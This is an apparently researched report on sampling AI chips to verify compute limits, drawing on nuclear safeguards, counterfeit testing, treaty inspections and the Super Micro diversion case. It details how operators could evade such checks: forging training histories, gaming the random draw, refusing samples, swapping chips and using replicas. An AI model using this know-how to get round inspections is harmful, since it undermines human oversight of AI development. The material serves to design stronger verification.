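| 1 | 384 | 25 | 98% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40% |
| 96 | 4 | 100 | 15% |

The state does best by taking 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, because 28 is the largest number the camera cannot detect. The probability of detection is then 13.15%, and inspectors report this worst-case figure for the plan. Taking one more pin from each assembly would triple the risk of detection.

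A similar calculation shows how to divide a sample among the instruments. Joyce and colleagues also describe a pool of 2,000 assemblies where the inspectors want a 50% chance of detection. If the state steals from 14 assemblies, the inspectors need 97 precise measurements under the IAEA formula. If it takes 95 pins from each assembly, it needs five assemblies, and the inspectors need 259 measurements at least as good as the camera's. If it empties four assemblies, they need about 318 measurements of any kind. The 97 precise measurements count toward the 259, and those 259 count toward the 318, so the plan is 97 precise measurements, 162 with the camera and 59 with the simple device, as in the paper.

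### Three levels of chip inspection

The steps of a chip inspection also take different amounts of work. Reading a serial number is quick, and comparing the log with the operator's report takes longer. Checking a transcript on a trusted cluster takes by far the most work, but it is the only step that can expose a false history.

Suppose inspectors in the reference facility check 30 serial numbers, read the logs of 12 of those chips, and check the transcripts behind three of the logs. If the operator leaves the forbidden run out of its report, the 12 log readings have a 99% chance of exposing it. If the operator reports the snapshots under a forged history, only the three transcript checks can expose the run, and they have a 69% chance of including an involved chip. The chance of detection is lower still if a transcript check can miss a forgery. An operator who knew the plan would choose the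 forgery, much as a state would choose to take 28 pins.

The nuclear plan saves money in a way that a chip inspection cannot. A state that wants to evade the rough instruments has to take less from each item, so it must falsify more items, and inspectors need fewer precise measurements to find one. The plan therefore needs only 97 precise measurements, compared with 318 rough ones. But an operator can forge a history without using any more chips, so inspectors need as many transcript checks as they would need log readings against an operator who left the run out.

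However, the work needed for a transcript check depends more on the number of runs than on the number of chips. If three sampled chips hold snapshots from one declared run, the cluster has to verify only one history and then match three shards to it. A facility that devotes most of its chips to a few large runs would therefore take less work per chip to check than one with thousands of small experiments.

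The order of the checks also matters more for chips than for nuclear material. In a nuclear inspection, the precise measurement catches anything the rough one would, because both look for missing material. A transcript check is of little use unless inspectors have confirmed the chip's serial number, since the log might come from a different chip.

### Splitting a theft between strata

The IAEA has usually planned each stratum separately, assuming the state would take the whole goal amount from a single stratum. Bevill and colleagues calculate what happens if the state takes a little from several. Their example is an enrichment plant with 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched uranium and 600 of natural uranium. The numbers are invented but representative.

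The natural uranium is the easiest single target. Its goal amount is 10,000 kilograms, and each cylinder holds 8,000. Inspectors make 40 quick measurements, 20 medium and 4 precise. A state that took 5,000 kilograms from each of two cylinders would face a 20% chance of detection. Under the three-error rule, its best choice is to take about 714 kilograms, or 9%, from each of 14 cylinders, which lowers the chance to 13.2%. Almost all of that chance comes from the medium and precise measurements. The quick measurements have less than a 1% chance of exposing a loss that small.

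The state does even better by stealing from more than one stratum. It can take almost all the material in one cylinder of enriched uranium, which gives it 80% of a significant quantity, and get the remaining 20% from depleted uranium. The chance of detection is then 11.2%, lower than if it stole from only one stratum. In a second example, with four strata of plutonium, splitting the theft this way lowers the chance of detection from 90.8% to 84.6%.

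Chip inspectors who sample old and new chips separately also have to plan for the worst split of a run between the two groups, meaning the one hardest to detect, as in the earlier example with five chips from each. This is easier for chips than for uranium, because the operator cannot adjust how much to take from each item based on what the instrument can detect. Bevill and colleagues needed about 25 seconds of preparation on a computer to search for the worst split, with three strata and a hundred possible amounts in each.

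### Testing the assumptions by simulation

All these formulas make simplifying assumptions, for example that a state takes the same amount from every item it falsifies and that an instrument's errors follow a bell curve. Researchers have tested such assumptions by simulating thousands of inspections on a computer and counting how many detect the theft. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) describes this method in detail.

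Joyce and colleagues simulated the pool of 2,500 assemblies 10,000 times for each theft and got the same results as the formula. They then tried an unequal theft from the pool of 2,000, with 4 pins missing from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins missing from each of 10 others. Inspectors following the 50% plan caught it 91% of the time. The mixture was a bad choice for the state because the precise scanner could detect all 31 assemblies and the camera could detect 10 of them. When Joyce and colleagues replaced the sharp detection thresholds with bell curves, the detection rate rose only to 92%.

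The simulation also exposed a mistake in earlier work by Krieger, one of the paper's authors, who had argued that taking the less precise measurements first would lower the chance of detection. The simulated inspections gave a 91% chance of detection in either order. The team traced the difference to an error in counting the remaining defective assemblies, and then proved that the order never matters for this type of theft. The proof assumes that nobody changes the items between measurements, which chip inspectors could not take for granted.

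The rough instruments are harder to model. For *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), researchers took readings from reactor fuel elements with a handheld radiation detector, the HM-5, as they removed plates one at a time. They fitted curves to the readings and used these in the simulation instead of the usual bell curve. Their results suggest that the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements is considerably more complicated than the equal-theft assumption implies. Joyce and colleagues consider a logistic curve, which rises gradually from almost no chance of detection to near certainty, the most realistic model.

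Nobody has done the equivalent for chips. A test would need chips with known histories, some with accurate records and some with records falsified by a team trying to avoid detection, and inspectors who did not know which were which. The results would replace the 70% figures assumed earlier to illustrate chip sensitivity. The simulation would be easy and could include failures that affect many chips at once, which the simple formulas leave out.

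### Inspections at short notice

Inspectors who sample a plant once a year learn little about material that arrived and left between visits. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, they also normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although they may make some visits without warning. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government lab, proposed a different arrangement in 1984. Inspectors later adopted it at some fuel plants under the name short-notice random inspections.

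The operator enters each day's receipts and products into a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer, before it knows whether an inspection will follow. It also agrees to keep those items on site for a fixed time. Inspectors arrive on random dates, open the mailbox and measure a sample of the declared items. An operator who enters a false figure for a cylinder must therefore do so before knowing whether inspectors will come, and must keep the cylinder on site, where they could measure it.

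*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1994) describes a six-month trial at Westinghouse's nuclear fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina. Staff made daily declarations about incoming uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies. IAEA inspectors made eight surprise visits, in most cases travelling straight from Canada, and checked both with radiation detectors. The trial showed that the main elements of the scheme were practical at a large plant. It tested only feasibility, so it provides no evidence of how often the method would catch a cheating operator.

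Operators dislike holding goods back, and inspectors dislike travelling. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated the trade-off for a uranium enrichment plant where inspectors want a 50% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity in a year:

| Random inspections a year | Days the operator must hold each cylinder |
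|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

Multiplying the two numbers in each row gives between 192 and 200 days, so inspectors can halve the holding time by visiting about twice as often. Boyer and colleagues recommend 10 to 14 visits.

They also considered an operator who secretly enriches extra uranium with 20% of the plant's capacity. This would take 19 days, and inspectors could see the evidence only while the undeclared cylinders were connected. With r random visits spread over the 351 days when the operator might try this, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r, which passes 50% at 13 visits. An operator who used half as much capacity would need twice as long, so seven visits would be enough to pass 50%. A slow training run is nearly as easy to catch as a fast one for the same reason.

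The mailbox is the nuclear practice that carries over most directly to chips, since Shavit's operators would also report their hashes before they knew which chips the inspectors would choose. Random inspection dates help too, because an operator who expects a visit every 90 days has time to prepare. A chip can keep its hashes for months while staying in service, whereas a fuel plant has to hold finished goods in a warehouse.

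Holding snapshots instead uses up the operator's storage. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a facility with 200,000 chips takes 20,000 snapshots a day. If each one filled an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, the operator would have to store 1.6 petabytes a day, or 144 petabytes for a 90-day holding period. The real figure would be lower, because weights usually occupy only part of the memory, but operators would still have a reason to ask for frequent inspections and short holding periods, as they do in the nuclear case.

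### Counterfeit electronic parts

Buyers of electronic parts sample to catch counterfeits. Military equipment often stays in service for decades after manufacturers stop making the parts inside it, and replacements then come from brokers. Some of these parts are recycled, meaning they were pulled off scrapped circuit boards and sold as new. Others are remarked, with the original label sanded off and a newer date or higher grade printed in its place. Cloned parts are unauthorised copies of the design, and are the hardest to recognise because they show no wear or alteration.

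In 2012 a US Senate Armed Services Committee inquiry reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in military supplies in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. The same year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published the results of its own test purchases. It had used a fictitious company to buy 16 parts through online trading platforms. It ordered twelve under real part numbers, and a laboratory found all of them to be suspect. Sellers also supplied the other four, even though GAO had made up their part numbers.

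US defense rules now rely mainly on the source of a part. Large contractors must have a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits, and should buy from the original manufacturer or its authorized sellers where they can. Testing matters most for parts bought elsewhere. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes AS5553 for companies that buy parts, AS6081 for independent distributors, and AS6171 for test laboratories. AS6171 sorts purchases into five levels of risk, from very low to critical, and calls for more tests at higher levels.

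The original 2012 edition of AS6081 gives fixed sample sizes for lots of 200 parts or more. In a smaller lot, the distributor tests the same number, or every part if the lot has fewer than that. The last column below is calculated from the sample-size formula, assuming that the test always recognises a counterfeit.

| Test | Parts sampled | Destroys the part? | Share of counterfeits that gives a 90% chance of finding one |
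|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed visual inspection | 122 | No | 1.9% |
| X-ray | 45 | No | 5% |
| Solvents, to reveal remarking | 3 | Can ruin the surface | 54% |
| Chemical analysis of the metal leads | 3 | No | 54% |
| Opening the package to examine the silicon | 3 | Yes | 54% |

As in a nuclear inspection, many items get the cheap test and few get the expensive one. The small samples at the bottom of the table work well only when counterfeits make up much of the lot. Bad lots may often be like this, because a seller with a machine for remarking parts has little reason to remark only a few. If 90% of the parts are counterfeit, testing three will find at least one counterfeit 99.9% of the time. GAO's 16 out of 16 is consistent with this, but GAO asked for rare, outdated or non-existent parts and favoured the cheapest offers, so its result does not show how common counterfeits are in ordinary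 purchases.

No one knows how many counterfeits get through. In 2016, GAO counted 526 reports of suspect parts submitted to the government's shared database over five years. It also found that the Defense Department was not checking whether its agencies reported everything they should, and had no standard for how much evidence a report required. Even with perfect reporting, a count of detected counterfeits would be little help in estimating how many were missed. A convincing clone might pass every test in the table except the last, which is done on only three parts.

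### Where the comparison with counterfeits fails

A sample of three would be too small for chips. It would detect the reference run 69% of the time if drawn from the run's own facility, but only 2% of the time if drawn from a national list of 10 million chips. Even a sample of 122 from the national list, as many as in a visual inspection of parts, would detect the run only 54% of the time.

A shipment of parts in a buyer's warehouse also stays the same while the buyer chooses what to test, because the seller no longer has access to it. The seller can learn from rejected shipments and improve the next one, but it can't replace the three parts that a laboratory is about to open. The operator of a data center, however, keeps control of the chips until inspectors reach them.

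The evidence also differs. A re-marked part shows signs of sanding, and a laboratory can compare a doubtful part with a genuine one from the manufacturer. But a chip used in a forbidden run is genuine, in good condition, and identical to its neighbours except for the data in its log. Physical tests for tampering would find nothing wrong with a chip if its operator left the log intact and forged the history behind it.

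Reading a chip's log does not destroy the chip, so inspectors could read hundreds of logs and return every chip to service. Electronics buyers open only three parts, partly because they cannot sell or install them afterwards. Chip inspectors would also have to limit destructive tests, such as comparing a chip's circuits with the published design to rule out a hidden flaw, because an H100 is far more valuable than most of the parts buyers test. A few chips could be enough to find a flaw introduced at the factory, since every chip of the same design would have it.

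## How can chips be chosen so that neither side can predict or steer the choice?

The detection probabilities above assume that nobody has interfered with the draw. An operator who learns early which six chips inspectors want can focus on disguising what those six were used for. An inspector who can steer the draw could use the visit to spy. Suppose a company is developing a secret product on 576 of the 200,000 chips in the reference facility. A random sample of six has a 1.7% chance of including any of them, but an inspector with a free choice can ask for one. So the draw must be impossible for either side to predict or control, and both must be able to check it afterwards.

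Existing proposals for chips mostly let the inspector draw the sample. In Baker's proposal, inspectors name a random sample of chips by identifier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that the US Commerce Department or accredited auditors pick random serial numbers, and that owners ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Under both proposals, the operator has to trust that the inspector's list is random. Cryptographic tools would remove the need for this trust, but nobody appears to have combined them into a procedure for chips.

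### A protocol for the draw

One way of combining them would be this:

1. The operator sorts the declared inventory by serial number, gives it to the inspector in confidence, and publishes a hash of it.
2. The inspector picks a long secret number and publishes its hash. Both sides agree on a public source of random numbers and the exact time at which they will use it.
3. At that time, the source publishes a number that neither side could have known.
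4. The inspector joins the hash of the list, the secret number and the public number, and hashes the result. This gives the seed, the number that determines the sample.
5. A program that both sides have examined turns the seed into six positions on the list.
6. On arrival, the inspector reveals the secret number. The operator checks it against the hash from step 2 and runs the program to confirm that it picks the same six chips.

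Only the inspector knows the sample between steps 5 and 6, which leaves the operator less time to tamper with the chosen chips.

The operator must commit to the chip list, and the inspector to the secret number, before the public number appears. An operator who knew everything else in the seed could make small changes to the list, such as leaving out one chip, until the program picked six chips that weren't used in the training run. In the reference case this would take about ten tries. With a sample of 36 chips, which misses the run less than once in a million draws, it would take about a million tries, which a computer could make in minutes. An inspector who could still change the secret number would need about 33,000 tries to get one particular chip into a sample of six.

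The inspector also has to fix the date of the visit in advance. Otherwise, if there were a new draw every day, the inspector could wait for one it liked, and a chip from the 576-chip project would come up after about two months on average. The inspector could seal the date along with the secret number, and would eventually have to open every sealed number, including those for draws it did not use.

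### Committing to the list

An ordinary hash of the whole inventory is enough if the inspector has a copy. A Merkle tree is more useful if outsiders, such as other parties to a treaty, need to check the draw without seeing the list. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. For 200,000 entries this takes 18 rounds. To prove that a chip was on the list, the operator reveals its entry and 18 hashes, from which anyone can recalculate the root. Because serial numbers are easy to guess, the operator should add a random number to each entry before hashing it.

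The inspector should still see the full list. Otherwise the operator could commit to 400,000 entries by listing uninvolved chips more than once. Chips involved in the run would then make up 16% of the entries, and six draws would catch the run only 65% of the time. The inspector would almost never notice the duplicates, because a sample of six is very unlikely to contain the same serial number twice.

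### Turning the seed into serial numbers

A careless rule for turning random numbers into choices can favour some chips. If a program picks from a list of 360 items by dividing a random number from 0 to 999 by 360 and using the remainder, remainders from 0 to 279 can arise in three ways but those from 280 to 359 in only two. Some items are therefore 50% more likely to be chosen than others. The program can avoid this by discarding any number outside the list's range and drawing another. In an example from the IAEA's 1982 manual, an inspector who needs 48 of 360 items does the same with three-digit numbers from a printed table. Three of the numbers come up twice, so the inspector needs 51 usable numbers to find 48 different items.

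A program can do the same by hashing the seed together with a counter (1, 2, 3, …) to get as many numbers as it needs. It can then use them in a Fisher–Yates shuffle, which swaps the first entry on the list with one chosen at random from the whole list, the second with one chosen from the second entry onward, and so on. After six swaps, the first six entries are the sample.

### Where the seed comes from

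The computer scientist Manuel Blum showed in 1981 how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin by telephone. In a version for inspections, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and add them. If either side picked at random, the sum is random, so neither has to trust the other. But whoever reveals last learns the result first and can break off, perhaps blaming a bad connection.

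A public randomness beacon publishes random numbers on a schedule. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that issues a signed number every minute. Users have to trust NIST not to choose the numbers or look at them early, and a Chinese operator under American inspection is unlikely to trust it. In another beacon, drand, companies, universities and other organisations compute each number jointly, so users need not trust any single one. A few dishonest members cannot predict or change the result, but if enough of them colluded, they could calculate future numbers in advance.

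An inspector can use a verifiable random function to generate the seed alone without being able to choose its value. *Flow* (2019), a blockchain design paper, uses one to assign computations to the participants who check them. Each checker signs a record of the work with a secret key, and the hash of the signature becomes the seed for a Fisher–Yates shuffle. Nobody can predict the sample without the key, but anyone can confirm it later from the signature. A chip inspector could sign the hash of the inventory in the same way, without needing a beacon. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to keep the key safe, because an operator who stole it could adjust the inventory until the sample missed the chips it wanted to hide. The inspector must also register the key before seeing the inventory, and the signature method must allow only one valid signature per inventory. Otherwise, the inspector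 could try different keys or signatures until it got a sample it liked.

A verifiable delay function helps when several parties contribute to the seed and the last one might adjust its number to suit itself. The function is a long chain of calculations that each need the previous result, so extra chips don't speed it up, but the answer is quick to check. If the parties have one minute to contribute and the calculation takes an hour, the last contributor cannot know the result in time to change its number, unless someone has hardware 60 times as fast as expected.

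Dice are the easiest method to explain. In Colorado, officials roll ten-sided dice in public to make a 20-digit seed for election audits, and software uses it to pick the ballots. Observers have to trust the dice and the people handling them. Two states that distrust each other could each roll their own die at the same moment, add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum, which is random if either die is fair. Since everyone sees the result at once, the roll should wait until inspectors are inside the building. This may suit a treaty between rivals better than more sophisticated methods, because it needs no outside organisation or secret key.

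### If the operator refuses

All these methods fail if the operator can reject a sample after seeing it. Suppose a sample has a 10% chance of missing the run, and the operator may reject one sample, perhaps by reporting a power failure. If the first sample would catch the run, the operator rejects it and gets another, which also has a 10% chance of missing. The chance of escape is then 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With r rejections it is 1 − 0.9^(r+1), which passes 50% at six rejections.

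The operator gains even more if it can excuse single chips. If it can claim that one of the six sampled chips is unavailable, and inspectors draw one replacement, its chance of escaping detection in the reference case rises from 9.8% to 29%. If inspectors don't replace the chip, the chance rises to 37%.

Refusing access to a sampled chip therefore has to count as a violation, just as if the chip had revealed the run. Avellar and Grunewald's version is milder: a chip that does not come back in time triggers an investigation or an on-site audit. This is a reasonable first response, provided that the operator has to explain the missing chip and cannot simply offer another.

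Some chips do fail in normal use. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the reference facility would replace about 900 chips a year, too few to hide 64,300 involved ones. The operator could report each failure on the day it happened and keep the broken chip for inspectors to examine. The chance that one of six sampled chips had failed since the previous day's report would then be about one in 13,500. The study's rate rests on only about five replacements a year, but even at ten times that rate, inspectors would rarely sample a chip that had failed since the last report.

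A few chips might still be missing for good reasons, such as a fire. Inspectors could excuse one missing chip and draw six more, which would keep the chance of escaping detection in the reference case at about 12%.

### How arms inspectors choose

The IAEA's 1982 manual tells inspectors not to pick the items that are easiest to reach, because a state would then falsify the others. It also tells them not to trust their own ability to choose at random. They can use a table of random numbers, a calculator or a computer list prepared before the trip, but they should never reuse a list at the same facility.

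The manual aims to stop the state from anticipating the sample, but its calculator method does this poorly by modern standards. The inspector enters a starting number, multiplies it by 997, keeps the part after the decimal point and repeats. In the manual's example with 360 items, the first item is number 53. A state that knew the method and saw inspectors go to item 53 could narrow the draw to two possible sequences, then tell which was right from the second item. The manual also gives the state no way to check that the draw was random.

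The Chemical Weapons Convention requires random selection for inspections of plants that make organic chemicals not on its control lists. The Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) draws the sites, for example with special software, and weights the draw by factors such as geographical balance and what it knows about each site. According to Sengupta (2018), the Secretariat inspected 521 of more than 4,560 such sites between April 2000 and December 2007, and member states have long argued over the selection method.

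New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let the inspecting side choose which site to visit. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, inspectors named the site within four hours of arriving in the country, and the host then had to get them there within 24 hours. Inspectors were limited to 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 under the earlier START I, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

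Every missile and heavy bomber under New START carried a permanent identifier that inspectors could read. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, compares such tags to car licence plates. Plates let inspectors verify the declared number of cars by sampling, because any car without a plate is illegal. Otherwise, checking a limit on the number of cars would mean gathering them all in one place to count them. Baker and colleagues would use samples in the same way to check the locations and owners of chips from the factory until their destruction.

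Random selection can also protect each side from rigged equipment supplied by the other. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a nuclear inspection in which the host presents several identical copies of a measuring device. The inspectors pick one at random to use on site and another to take apart at home. If the host had rigged the copies, the inspectors could find out without touching a device that had measured something secret. The same method could work for the machines that read chip logs or re-run training. MacArthur and colleagues warn that it is not a complete solution, because inspectors must be sure that nobody alters either copy after the draw, and the host keeps the one used on site. Sampled chips could also be altered after the draw.

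### Adding chips on suspicion

Inspectors may also have a lead, such as a tip from an employee. In the reference facility, a random chip has a 32% chance of being involved, so checking a suspected chip is more useful only if its chance is higher. On a national list of 10 million chips, a random chip's chance is 0.64%, so even a weak lead is worth following.

An operator could learn what makes inspectors suspicious and avoid it. The OPCW's method for choosing chemical plants to inspect shows how much this could matter. *Methodology for the Selection of Other Chemical Production Facilities for Inspection* (OPCW, 2011) divides sites into three pools. Roughly 70% of inspections come from Pool A, where the median relevance score was 47, compared with 9 and 1 in the other pools (OPCW, 2022). Within a pool, the score made little difference to which sites were chosen between 2020 and 2022 (OPCW,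 2023).

Suppose chip inspectors copied this and drew 70% of a national sample of 714 from the 2 million chips they considered most suspicious. They would almost certainly catch the reference run if it were among those chips. But an operator who knew the scheme could put the run among the other 8 million and have an 18% chance of escaping detection, compared with 1% under a plain random draw. It is safer to make the random sample large enough to meet the target by itself, and to inspect the suspicious chips in addition.

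These additions weaken the protection against spying, because an inspector could invent a suspicion to reach a trade secret. A quota like New START's would limit this. The rules could also let inspectors name only a building and use the seed to choose the chips inside it.

A draw that the operator can check might also expose an informant. The operator can run the program and see which chips on the inspectors' list are not in the output, and the inspectors must have added those because of a suspicion. Inspectors could hide this by committing to secret odds that favour the suspicious chips and using the seed to draw from the whole list with those odds. But the operator could not check the draw until the inspectors revealed the odds, and they would want to wait until the informant was safe.

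## Can chips be swapped, moved or faked before inspectors reach them?

In the reference case, a random sample of six chips contains about two that worked on the forbidden run. An operator who learns the six serial numbers before inspectors reach the chips therefore has to swap, move or fake only about two chips instead of 64,300. Chip sampling is most vulnerable between selection and inspection, because even a perfect log is useless if inspectors never see the chip.

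Suppose the operator can replace up to r of the sampled chips unnoticed. It will replace involved ones, so inspectors catch the run only if they draw more than r involved chips. If they draw n chips, the chance that they miss the run is the sum, for k from 0 to r, of

C(n, k) × φ^k × (1 − φ)^(n−k)

where φ is the involved share and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chips from n. Each term is the chance of drawing exactly k involved chips. With r = 0, only (1 − φ)^n remains, as in the ordinary calculation. If every involved chip that inspectors do examine reveals the run, they need the following samples in the reference facility:

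| Chips the operator can replace | 90% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 11 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 | 23 |
| 5 | 27 | 37 |
| 10 | 46 | 58 |

If ten of the sampled chips could be replaced unnoticed, inspectors would need to sample 58 chips instead of 12 for a 99% chance of detection. With a sample of only six, they would have a 63% chance of detection if one chip were replaced and 30% if two were. On the national list of 10 million chips, a sample of 714 contains, on average, fewer than five chips involved in the training run, and allowing for ten replacements would raise the sample to about 3,100.

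### What the notice period is worth

The number of chips an operator can replace depends on the notice period, the time between learning which chips inspectors have chosen and losing control of them. If one team of technicians needs h hours for a convincing replacement, k teams with t hours of notice can make kt/h replacements. Nobody appears to have published a realistic value for h, so this example assumes one hour. One team with a day's notice could replace 24 chips, and inspectors would need a sample of about 110 for 99% detection. Twelve teams could replace 288, and inspectors would need about 1,000. Each extra team means inspectors must examine around 80 more chips, so they cannot sensibly make up for long notice with larger samples. If the notice is too short for anyone to finish a replacement, a sample of twelve chips is enough again.

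Knowing the date of a visit helps an operator much less than knowing which chips inspectors will sample. Without the serial numbers, the operator would have to remove about 42,500 of the 64,300 chips involved in the training run from the facility and replace them with clean ones to cut the detection probability of a six-chip sample from 90% to 50%.

The protocol for the draw keeps the chosen serial numbers secret until inspectors arrive, but if one team has to visit six racks in several halls, the operator could still have hours of notice before the team reaches the last chip. Inspectors could instead name each chip only when someone is ready to walk to it, and let the operator check the draw at the end.

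The operator has already reported the hashes stored on every chip, so a replacement must also hold the hashes reported under the sampled serial number. If the firmware signs each log entry with the chip's own key, a clean chip cannot easily pass off another chip's log as its own. Inspectors must then establish that the chip they are shown is the one they asked for, and a criminal case in New York suggests that relying on labels for this can go badly wrong.

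### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The fullest official summary is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and everything in it is an allegation.

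Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use. The servers contained Nvidia chips that need a license for export to China. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China this way over about three weeks in April and May 2025.

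As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

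The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers (non-working copies) in warehouses where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. Super Micro's own auditors visited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department check that December, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and packed the dummies in Super Micro boxes. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

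The Justice Department's release does not state what first made investigators suspicious or whether the dummies fooled the officials who saw them. It credits the FBI and the Commerce Department with the investigation. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the dummies in the days before the visit, which an inspector arriving on the day would not have seen. Prosecutors also describe encrypted messages about quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to hide the scheme.

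Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court will sentence him in September 2027. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported Liaw's not-guilty plea in April. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* listed his trial for 2 November, but there seems to be no later report on whether it began. Chang remains a fugitive.

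Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Singapore is investigating separately. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

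A larger sample would not have helped the auditors, because reading the sticker on a good replica has a chip sensitivity of zero in the sample-size formula. Testing the hardware in one box might have been enough.

### Replicas: switch the chip on

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check company representatives' identities against names submitted in advance, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment works. They suggest using serial numbers only as a quick screen, since these can be forged, and confirming a chip's identity by powering it on and requesting an attestation, which an empty metal case cannot provide.

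The servers in the indictment were in boxes, so nobody would expect them to be running. Chip inspectors would need a rule for listed chips in storage, such as requiring the operator to connect any sampled chip to a test bench within an hour. A chip that cannot start would count as missing unless the operator had already reported it as broken.

Attestation shows that a particular key signed the answer, but not where the key is. A decoy in the rack could pass the inspector's question over the network to the real chip in another country and return that chip's answer. An inspector in the room can largely prevent this by unplugging the server from the network and sending the question from a laptop, though a hidden radio could still relay it.

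The other weakness is that an operator might be able to extract a chip's key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Computing system, which provides the attestation, to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes could potentially extract the keys. An operator could then make another chip pass attestation as any chip whose key it had extracted.

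### Hardware fingerprints

Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by its physical irregularities instead. Small manufacturing differences between chips affect how fast their parts work. In the test, the processing units inside a GPU race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip, so the list of results serves as a fingerprint.

The test starts from a seed, a number that determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits before each race. The manufacturer would record the fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and an inspector would later choose an unused seed from that set. An operator could not replay an old fingerprint, because each seed gives a different one.

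Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud service and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They used eight runs to register a chip and tried to recognise it from the other two. The closest match was the right chip 98.8% of the time with one run and 100% of the time with the better of two runs. Each run took about 2.9 seconds.

Twenty-four chips are very few compared with 200,000, and a larger set will contain more near-identical fingerprints. An inspection is easier in one respect, because inspectors only have to check each chip against its own record, not find it among all the others. But if a chip that had not been swapped failed to match its record 1.2% of the time, a sample of 58 would produce at least one false alarm in about half of all inspections. Inspectors would have to repeat the test, which takes seconds, on any chip that failed.

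Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay the same after years of heavy use, a change of temperature or being moved by truck. Nobody has shown that an operator couldn't imitate them with a good enough model of the chip, either. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different tests, so that an operator who had defeated the known ones might still be caught by a new one. Chips already in data centers have no factory record to compare them with. Inspectors could register them on a first visit, but would have to trust that the operator had not already swapped them.

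### Relocation: freezes, seals and cameras

An operator with several sites can also use genuine chips from one to fill gaps at another. Nuclear inspectors call this borrowing and visit several plants at the same time to prevent it. If chip inspectors check one site in March and another in April, the operator could show them the same genuine chips at both.

Choosing chips by serial number makes it harder for an operator to substitute borrowed chips, because each one has to pass for a particular missing chip. If the identity checks are sound, the operator must bring back the chip that inspectors asked for, along with its log. The operator could still hide chips used in the training run by moving them to a site that inspectors aren't visiting, even if the paperwork is accurate. Inspectors can prevent this by sampling from a single list of chips across all the operator's sites and sending teams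 on the same day to every site that has a sampled chip.

Inspectors also need a freeze on chip movement from when the operator commits to its inventory until they have secured the sample. New START had a similar rule, which restricted what could leave a missile base after inspectors named it and before they arrived. A freeze would disrupt a data center little, since the reference facility would have to replace only about 17 failed chips a week.

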